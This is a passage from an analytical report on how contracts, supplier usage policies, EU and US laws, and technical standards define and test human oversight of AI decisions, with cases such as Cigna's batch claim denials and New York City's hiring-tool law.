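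The ruling concerned the Department's power to exclude a supplier, so it didn't settle what "autonomous" or "human control" means in a contract. It may still affect how suppliers write these terms, because a company that asks for a firm limit now knows it could lose far more than the contract under negotiation. The trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

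The Department refused to let a supplier set limits on lawful operations, while OpenAI wanted a limit it could show its staff and the public. OpenAI's borrowed wording repeated the existing rules, so both could sign. Anthropic's prohibitions would have been harder to get around because they did not depend on Department policy, but the Department would not accept them.

### What Google agreed to

In April, Google confirmed a deal to supply its Gemini models for classified work for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. The contract is not public, but in passages quoted by journalists, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control".

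Unlike OpenAI's clause, Google's expressly includes target selection. It also doesn't depend on whether another rule requires human control. But "should" usually marks a preference, and "appropriate" is undefined. According to The Decoder, Google has no right to control or veto lawful government operations under another sentence in the contract. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept control of its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

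All three companies concentrated on weapons that act without a person, and none of the published wording prevents nominal human review. Suppose a model in a data centre proposes 80 targets an hour, and an officer approves each one after 30 seconds with only the model's summary to go on. OpenAI's clause wouldn't apply, because the model isn't directing a weapon independently. Anthropic's prohibition probably wouldn't apply either, since a person approves every strike. Google's wording might apply, if 30 seconds isn't "appropriate", but Google could not veto the practice.

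### Buying a targeting system with a human in the loop

An oversight requirement can appear in a supplier's usage terms, but the Department could also write one while planning a purchase. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Department's guidance would lead a team to do that. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Department's main process for buying custom software, and its surrounding policies and guides.

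The paper follows two hypothetical programmes through the pathway's planning phase. One is an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, with a human operator making the final decision. The other is ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Comparing them helps separate gaps specific to AI from gaps that affect all software.

Lugo and Davis divided the planning into five episodes: obtaining data, designing tests, securing the software, managing it over its life, and setting the constraints for human oversight. They then rated how well the guidance supported the team on a three-point scale:

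- **Explicit** means that it contains a direct mandate, a role, a trigger for a decision, or specific required content.
- **Partial** means that it covers the subject but is not specific enough for teams to apply it consistently.
- **Absent** means that it offers nothing meaningful at the point where the team has to decide.

The study rated the guidance on data for the targeting system as partial. It covered protecting the data and negotiating rights to use it, but did not specify how good the labels on the training data had to be. Across the study, the guidance consistently supported general cybersecurity but was weaker or absent on tracing a model's origins, noticing when its performance declines, and deciding when to retrain it.

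Human oversight had a similar weakness. Lugo and Davis found the controls for it scattered across supplementary documents instead of built into the plans and reviews that a programme has to complete. A team can therefore finish its planning without having to show that the operator can catch a bad recommendation. Whether it writes a test for this depends on who is on the team and which documents they use. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and making the required plans more specific.

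The study tested guidance on imaginary programmes, so it can't show how often real teams leave out a test of oversight, and a careful team might well add one. More generally, a congressional watchdog reported in October officials' view that real AI projects do not always follow the Department's guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

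Directive 3000.09 does not fill this gap. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon, senior officials must verify that the Department has demonstrated that the controls and training allow human judgment. But the targeting system in the study has a human in the loop who makes the final decision, so it would count as semi-autonomous at most, and no senior official would have to verify that the human can do the job. If it counted as a weapon, the Department would still have to test it and train its operators.

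## Who has to review the output under company contracts?

In the government contracts described so far, the buyer asks the supplier for human oversight. When a company buys access to an AI model, however, the supplier's standard terms usually require the customer to provide it.

Suppose the supplier of the benefits office's software built it on another company's language model. The office requires the supplier to keep a human in the loop, and the supplier has promised the model's developer much the same thing. But the caseworkers who would review the output work for the office, so the supplier has to pass the duty back to the office.

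### A duty to review and a warning to check

Many contracts mention checking an AI system's output without requiring anyone to do it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". A customer that decides no review is needed hasn't broken this clause, though it will have trouble blaming Anthropic if an output is wrong. If a contract required review, skipping it would be a breach even if the output was right.

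OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of outputs. Its earlier business terms (OpenAI, 2023) also included the words "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". Dropping those words probably made little legal difference, because "as appropriate" already left the choice to the customer.

Neither company promises that its model's answers are correct. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation. Its customers can request an auditor's report once a year, but the report covers security. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to their users.

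The duties to review are in a separate document, the usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of a model and uses allowed only under certain conditions. Anthropic's terms incorporate its policy, and OpenAI's agreement forbids uses that violate its policies, so a customer that breaks the policy also breaks the contract. These duties are easy to miss, because an Anthropic help page for companies launching a product lists review by a qualified professional among its "safety recommendations", while the company's policy requires such review for many uses.

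### What the usage policies require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, has the most detailed rule. It applies when a customer uses Claude to make a recommendation about a particular person in any of 11 areas, including credit, insurance, employment and public benefits. The policy requires a "qualified human-in-the-loop" and, unusually, explains the term.

The other large suppliers use shorter wording. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". Microsoft's April 2025 code of conduct for its business AI services requires "appropriate human oversight" of applications that could seriously affect someone. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits certain automated decisions "without human supervision".

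| Supplier | Which uses need a human | What the human must do | Stated qualification | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recommendations about an individual in 11 listed areas | Meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone relies on it or acts on it, with authority to change it | Training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | A warning, limits on use, suspension or loss of access |
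| OpenAI | High-stakes actions in areas such as housing, insurance and medicine | "Human review", which the policy does not define | None for most uses; a licensed professional for tools that give advice requiring a licence | Loss of access or "other penalties", with a right to appeal |
| Microsoft | Applications that may affect a person's legal position, finances, job or rights, or cause harm | "Appropriate human oversight" | None | Loss of access, at Microsoft's sole discretion |
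| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in high-risk areas | "Human supervision" | None | The policy does not specify |

"Supervision" and "oversight" may not require a human in the loop. A supplier could reasonably call the benefits office's veto window "supervision" under Google's policy, and it might count as "appropriate" oversight under Microsoft's. It would breach Anthropic's policy, because any refusal the supervisor had not reached by 5 p.m. would go out without review.

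Anthropic's clause specifies who must act, what they must do and when. A software company could build several features from it: a lock that holds back each refusal, a control for changing the result, a list of staff qualified to use that control, and a line in the letter telling the claimant that AI was involved, which the policy also requires. But the policy does not define "meaningfully" or require a log, so it is unclear whether an experienced caseworker who glances at each refusal for ten seconds would comply.

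The policy also lets a customer pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a public benefit without human review, where the law allows it and the result is "wholly favorable" to the person. A reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify. The benefits office made nearly the same choice when it limited its test to refusals, reductions and stoppages. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it protects only the claimant. If the software wrongly approves claims, the office loses money, and no one is required to check those approvals.

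Some of the exclusions are more troubling, such as the one for internal summaries and analysis that are not "the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". Suppose Claude summarises a claimant's file and puts a missing payslip in the first line. The caseworker may well refuse the claim for that reason without opening the file, yet the supplier could argue that the software only produced a summary. Federal agencies can use a similar exclusion by claiming that an AI system's output is not the "principal basis" for a decision.

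### How the wording has moved

An earlier version of Anthropic's clause was simpler and covered more material. For the uses it listed, a qualified professional had to review any content before it reached the company's consumers. In its 2025 update, Anthropic clarified that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The 2026 text has no such limit and expressly covers screening job applicants and evaluating workers, which employers often do with internal tools that no consumer sees.

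Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the new policy no longer requires human review of automatically generated content that a customer publishes for outside readers.

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The current version more broadly prohibits automating high-stakes "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps. An AI agent that files an immigration form for someone may not have made a decision, but it has made a submission that could affect that person's rights.

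OpenAI also changed its rule on professional advice. The October 2025 version, quoted by the law firm Baker Donelson, prohibited using OpenAI's tools for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The new version covers building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others. That puts the duty more clearly on the company selling a legal or medical chatbot, but "appropriate involvement" is still undefined. A lawyer who approved the chatbot's instructions once, before launch, could claim to have been involved.

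### What a breach costs the customer

A model supplier can enforce its policy without going to court. Rijo notes that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation, but its new policy lets it act if it suspects one. Anthropic's commercial terms require slightly more, allowing it to suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the policy. It then owes nothing for the customer's losses. If Anthropic suspended the benefits software over its refusals, the office would lose the software for all 600 of the day's claims.

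But a model supplier can't easily notice nominal review. It can monitor what customers send to the model and what comes back, but any record of whether a caseworker then opened the documents would be in the software company's own logs. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, so Anthropic could ask for those logs, but it would first need a reason to. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using automated systems and human review to detect misuse, and its examples include fraud and attempts to get around safety protections. The threat of losing access therefore gives a customer little reason to pay for careful reading.

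Lawsuits by outsiders create a second cost. If a claimant sued Anthropic over a refusal that nobody had reviewed, the software company would have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages a court awarded, because Anthropic's terms make customers cover claims related to use that violates the policy. The terms normally cap each side's liability at the past year's fees, but the cap does not apply here. Anthropic's promise to defend its customers covers only intellectual property claims.

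OpenAI's 2025 agreement goes further by requiring the customer to cover claims related to its own application whether or not it broke any policy. A software company that carefully reviewed every refusal would still have to cover such a claim, so this part of the contract gives it no extra reason to review. Careful review might still prevent the claim, however.

If the two sides disagree about what "meaningfully" requires, the customer cannot count on the rule that ambiguous wording is read against its drafter. Anthropic wrote its standard terms, but they provide that neither party counts as the drafter. Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes to arbitration, and an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind anyone in later cases. If a customer won a dispute over what human review means, other customers might never learn of it.

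### Agents and machines

An AI agent can take dozens of steps between one human instruction and the next, so the customer has to decide which steps a person must review. The suppliers' policies offer little guidance. Anthropic makes users responsible for everything their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, and applies the same review requirement to agents as to any other use. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent, a product that operates websites for its user, prohibit automated decisions in sensitive areas "without human involvement", an even vaguer term than "human review".

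Microsoft separately requires customers using autonomous systems to give people adequate controls to monitor the system's actions, detect anomalies and intervene "when appropriate", especially where an action is sensitive or irreversible and may cause harm. The customer must also document what the system can do by itself. These duties describe a human on the loop, and a developer could use them to start designing a control panel.

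None of the four policies sets a spending limit or names a step at which an agent must stop and wait for approval. A company that wants its purchasing agent to request approval before paying more than $500, or before accepting a new supplier's terms, has to write that rule itself. It could easily test the spending rule by giving the agent an invoice for $501 and checking whether the payment goes through without approval.

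The most testable oversight wording in any of these policies applies to physical equipment. If Claude controls a machine that could injure someone, and nobody approves each action, Anthropic requires that:

- a qualified person can observe the machine and stop it at any time;
- the machine stops, or holds a safe state, when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services;
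- the equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, enforces any limits on such things as speed, force or dose.

An inspector could press the stop button, unplug the network cable, and have the model order a speed above the limit. The machine would pass or fail each test. Nobody has to decide what "meaningful" or "appropriate" means, because the policy describes what the equipment does instead of how attentive the person is. However, the policy doesn't limit how many machines one person may watch.

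There is no such test for a refused claim. A refusal letter has no safe state, and it is much harder to observe whether someone has considered a file properly than whether a robot arm has stopped.

### Doctors who denied claims in seconds

Health insurers relied on nominal human review before they had language models. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system at the insurer Cigna. The software compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, a company doctor could deny it without opening the patient's file, and doctors signed such denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

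Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records the reporters obtained. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine, fairly cheap procedures, that the review happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, and that the software only matched codes and did not use AI. The last point is probably correct, and it exposes a weakness in rules written only for AI. Anthropic's policy, for example, exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgment about the individual. But a patient whose claim is denied after treatment still gets the bill, and Cigna did not explain in its reply what a doctor contributes in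 1.2 seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to go ahead.

A similar lawsuit against UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, depended more directly on the wording of the insurer's documents. The plaintiffs alleged that the company had used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth said the program was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge let the breach of contract claim continue because UnitedHealth had told patients in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

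Both rulings came early in the cases and took the patients' allegations as true, so they did not settle whether either company's review was adequate. They show that a plain promise of human judgment can give people grounds to sue, even if the contract sets no standard for that judgment. The patients had a stronger claim because they were insured under the documents that made the promise. A person refused a public benefit usually has no such claim under the contract between the agency and its software supplier.

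Several states then passed laws requiring human involvement. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. AI tools in the process must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making such adverse decisions, even in part.

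Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, addresses the Cigna problem most directly. It requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly break that law. But neither Arizona nor California sets a minimum review time, and a regulator would need the insurer's own records to learn how long a review took.

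## How do laws and technical standards define human oversight?

Arizona's insurance law covers one kind of decision by one kind of professional. A general AI law tends to use broader words because it has to describe human oversight for systems as different as exam marking, hiring and face recognition. An inspector could check some of the things these definitions require, such as a stop button, a training record, a locked screen or a name in a log, but could not check whether oversight is "meaningful" or "effective" unless somebody specified how to measure it.

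### Article 14, item by item

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For benefits software, the supplier is the provider and the public authority is the deployer.

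Most of the duty falls on the provider. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. An inspector could ask which kinds of misuse the provider considered. But the word "aim" makes a breach hard to prove, because a provider whose system harmed someone can still claim it aimed to prevent the harm.

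Paragraph 3 lists the measures that the EU model clauses left out. The provider can build measures into the system when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. So the supplier of the benefits software could build the lock on refusals, or write in the instructions that caseworkers should open the documents. Both appear to be allowed if they are "commensurate" with the risk, and the second costs the supplier almost nothing.

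Paragraph 4 lists the five abilities that the model clauses copy, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, which means the paragraph concerns what the product makes possible. If an inspector finds that caseworkers never override the system, the provider can point to the override control and blame the caseworkers' office.

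The item on automation bias is the hardest to enforce. The provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but a caseworker with two minutes for each claim can be aware of it and have no time to correct for it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that a focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. They question whether the Act should require awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. They want technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and both providers and deployers to be accountable.

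Article 26 sets out most of the deployer's duties. The office must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An inspector could ask for a list of the overseers, their training records and their permissions in the software. But the Act lets the office organise its own staff, and sets no minimum number of overseers or minimum time for each decision. An office that assigned 600 claims a day to one well-trained supervisor with full authority would satisfy most of what the inspector can check on paper.

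### Two people for some biometric systems

The strictest rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

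This requirement is close to testable because it specifies who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty and how many people are needed. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result, so an inspector could take 100 matches that led to a police stop and check whether each has two names beside it. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows the system to record the two verifications automatically, which gives a supplier good reason to build a screen that asks for two logins.

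Two officers could still each confirm a match in a second. The article does not define "separately", so it is unclear whether the second officer may see the first one's answer. The rule also does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these uses can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

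### When Article 14 applies

Most rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits, hiring and remote biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

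Until then, a buyer that wants these duties has to put them in the contract. Once the rules apply, a provider or deployer that breaks them can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As with contract damages, a large fine changes what a supplier builds only if an inspector can tell whether a product has real oversight.

### The European standard

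Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the missing detail. Providers do not have to follow them, but if the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities would then have to disprove that the system conforms. If the standard on oversight required only a documented procedure, an authority that doubted the procedure worked would have to prove that it didn't.

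The standards are late, which is one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

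The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described it that way in February. CEN and CENELEC then split the draft. A July list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) puts logging in Part 1, transparency in Part 2 and human oversight in Part 3 (prEN 18229-3). Germany's standards body published Part 3 on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

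The draft contains requirements as well as guidance, and its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers several subjects that Article 14 leaves out:

- the time a person has to react, and what to do when nobody could intervene in real time;
- overload and conflict;
- three categories of oversight: reviewing afterwards, responding to alerts, and monitoring continuously;
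- limits on the risk that remains when the provider relies on the deployer's measures;
- testing for automation bias, in addition to awareness of it;
- technical means of blocking biometric identifications that nobody has reviewed, and of keeping the reviewers independent.

Judging by its headings, the draft looks much more useful than Article 14 alone. A clause on reaction time could make a supplier calculate how long an overseer needs to react and show that the system allows that much time, as some vehicle rules do for a driver who has to take back control. The benefits office needs a block on unreviewed refusals like the draft's block on unreviewed identifications, but the draft appears to require one only for biometric systems.

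No heading in the draft mentions a minimum detection rate or a maximum workload. A standard can require testing without setting a pass mark. If the clause on automation bias lets each provider choose its own test and acceptable result, an inspector can check that a test took place but cannot easily fail the product for a poor score. No single threshold would suit every system, but the standard could still require each provider to state its own threshold in advance and report the result.

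Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes inspectors' choice between checklists and empirical tests. A checklist is cheap and gives consistent answers, but a system can pass it even if its overseers catch nothing. An empirical test measures whether real people working with the real system prevent harm, but it costs far more, and someone has to decide which harms to test for. If a standard allows both, many providers will probably choose the checklist.

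The draft could still change. If it wins enough support in its enquiry, the vote by national members that follows a period of public comment, CEN and CENELEC may skip the usual final vote. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the comments would then be held for the next version, so someone who asked for a threshold this autumn might not see one in the first edition. The draft could also fail its enquiry, as the quality-management draft did in January 2026 after attracting 1,288 comments. That draft needed further work before publication.

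Sanchez-Graells's worry about leaving public decisions to standards bodies is relevant to the EU's AI standards. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make their development more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14. Suppliers can use it, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

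### Two standards without a pass mark

The international draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), addresses similar topics but has much less force. It defines human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems, and applies to organisations of every kind. It builds on an earlier ISO/IEC specification about keeping AI systems controllable. Members voted on the draft in February 2026, and it was still under development in July.

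ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance, as its title indicates, and sets no requirements that a supplier could fail. A contract that demands "compliance with ISO/IEC 42105" would therefore give the buyer little to enforce. The buyer would do better to choose the recommendations it needs and rewrite each one as a requirement, with "shall", a threshold and a test.

IEEE 3119, a standard the engineering association IEEE published in 2025, sets out a process for government agencies buying AI: define the problem, evaluate the vendor, evaluate the product, negotiate the contract, and monitor it afterwards. An auditor could check whether an agency completed and recorded each step. The standard lets the agency decide how much risk to accept and sets no minimum for how well reviewers must perform. An agency could probably follow the whole process and still sign a contract that asks for "a human in the loop",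 but it would have had several chances to ask what the phrase meant. That could have helped the US cities whose staff struggled to question vendors.

### What counts as "meaningful"?

Some legislatures have tried to rule out nominal review by requiring human involvement to be "meaningful". New York State's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, allowed state agencies to use automated decision-making only under "meaningful human review" for public benefits and for other decisions that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limits and functions, be trained to use it, and have authority to approve, deny or change its decisions.

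An inspector can check two of those conditions directly by asking for training records and by logging in as a reviewer to try to change a decision. Understanding is harder to check, but an inspector could give reviewers a short test. The definition sets no requirements for time or information, so a trained reviewer with full authority might qualify even with only three seconds per case. Lawmakers amended the Act early in 2025 and put more emphasis on disclosure and an inventory of AI tools, so the original definition is a better guide to drafting than to what agencies must do today.

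The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines much less. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act sets no threshold for how much profiling is too much, so for now an inspector has to argue from the facts of each case. The government can make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful, so it could add a test later without a new Act.

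Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, bases its human oversight requirements on a federal system's impact level. A department answers a questionnaire about the system, and the score places it in one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, and Level IV covers very serious and irreversible ones. The system can decide by itself at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision and the department must build defined points of human involvement into the process.

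Whether a person must make the decision therefore depends on a published score instead of an official's sense of what is "suitable". Outsiders can read the department's answers and dispute them. However, the department scores its own system and gets a reduction if it has taken enough precautions, such as consulting experts and testing its data. The reduction would move a system with a raw score of 55% from Level III to Level II, where no human has to make the decision. This may be reasonable if the precautions work. The directive is clearer about when a person must decide than about how they must do it.

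The "confirm all" button in the benefits office is useful for comparing these definitions, because a supervisor who presses it does not look at any individual claim.

| Definition | What an inspector could check | Would "confirm all" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, five abilities | The controls work, and the instructions explain them | Possibly, if the supervisor can also reverse a decision |
| AI Act, two-person rule | The log names two verifiers for each match | No, though two people clicking separately on each match might |
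| New York's original definition | Training records and the power to change decisions | Possibly, if the supervisor is trained |
| UK Act | No fixed item; the extent of profiling is one factor | Probably not, but a regulator or court would have to decide |
| Canada, Levels III and IV | The published score, the defined points of involvement, and who made the final decision | Arguably, since nothing goes out until the supervisor acts |

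### When adding a person removes a duty

All of these laws call for human involvement because it is meant to protect people. Some also use it to decide whether other protections apply, which changes what a supplier gains from adding a reviewer. If a rule covers only decisions made without a human, a supplier could add an "accept" button that takes a caseworker two seconds per claim. An office handling 600 claims a day would then spend 20 minutes of staff time on review and might avoid the rule altogether.

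Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. None of these rights apply if a human takes part in the original decision.

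The 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities say that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture. This is similar to New York's definition, but usefully adds the requirement to consider the data.

The Court of Justice of the EU limited the exemption further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it explained the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about her, because it only supplied the score and the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

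The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were concerned that treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

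Under the judgment, what the human does matters more than what the role is called. This is awkward for the supplier, because whether its score counts as a decision depends on how its customers use it. The Court did not specify when a customer draws too strongly on a score. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it, but the answer is less obvious if the lender refuses 60.

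To know its legal position, a supplier would need to log how often reviewers depart from its product's output. Some suppliers may prefer not to keep this log, because it would also reveal any review that was only nominal. It is safer to build the explanation and the means of contesting a decision into the product, so that the customer has both whichever way a court rules.

The AI Act contains a similar exemption, and the Court's reasoning may help in interpreting it. Under Article 6, in the version reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment or improves work that a human has already finished. A supplier might design a file summary to fit this description, even if caseworkers decide from the summary alone. The exemption does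 not apply to systems that profile people, which are always high-risk when built for a listed use. Canada's directive goes further by covering systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a step where an official approves the system's output.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented example of a law with an exemption that depends on a human's role. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity no more than a year before using it, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

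The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's. Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by weighting the software's score at 30%, past experience at 35%, and a recruiter's rating of the application at 35%. The law does not apply because other criteria outweigh the score, even though the score can still decide which of two similar applicants gets an interview. The words "principal basis" give US federal agencies a similar way to avoid coverage.

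For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The study cannot show that hundreds of employers gave recruiters the main say over the software to escape the law, because a missing audit has several possible explanations that outsiders cannot tell apart. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may have given its recruiters the main say long before the law, or may have changed its process to avoid the audit. It may also have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish the results, or ignored the law. The researchers call the situation "null compliance" because the employer decides whether its own tool is covered, so a missing audit proves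 neither compliance nor a violation.

Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often, and employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. These results are hard to interpret because the tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or not posted their audits.

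A later audit by the New York State Comptroller gives more reason to suspect plain non-compliance. In December 2025 the auditors reported that the city's enforcement had been ineffective. They found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where city officials had found only one. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test questions about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75% of the calls.

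These were only potential violations, and the auditors were examining the city's enforcement, not the employers' reasons. To show that companies added or promoted a human reviewer to escape the law, researchers would need the hiring software's settings and instructions from before and after July 2023. A drop in a score's weight from 60% of the total to 30% that summer would be good evidence, especially if the same candidates still got the jobs. Local Law 144 does not require employers to keep or publish those settings or instructions.

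## How have safety standards set conditions for relying on a human?

Engineers in older industries also rely on people to catch a machine's failures, but several of those industries no longer count a person's presence alone as protection. A nuclear plant can take "credit" for an operator's action, meaning count it in the safety analysis, only if the plant shows that the operator can act in time. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set a time test for this. Designers had to automate any action that failed the test or change the system.

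Regulators and standards bodies have since written similar conditions for chemical plants and automated cars. Aircraft certification also had such a rule, but the reaction time Boeing relied on was badly wrong.

### Thirty minutes from what?

The basic test for an operator's action compares two times:

*t*(available) > *t*(required) + margin

The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the point where harm becomes unavoidable. The time required covers everything the operator has to do, such as noticing the alarm, working out what is wrong, finding the procedure, reaching the controls and checking that the action worked.

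For fast faults, European regulators prefer automatic action to relying on this comparison. Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, safety systems should start automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. The association of western European regulators uses the same figure for reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for human actions in the control room and 60 minutes for those elsewhere in the plant. A plant can still rely on earlier human action with justification.

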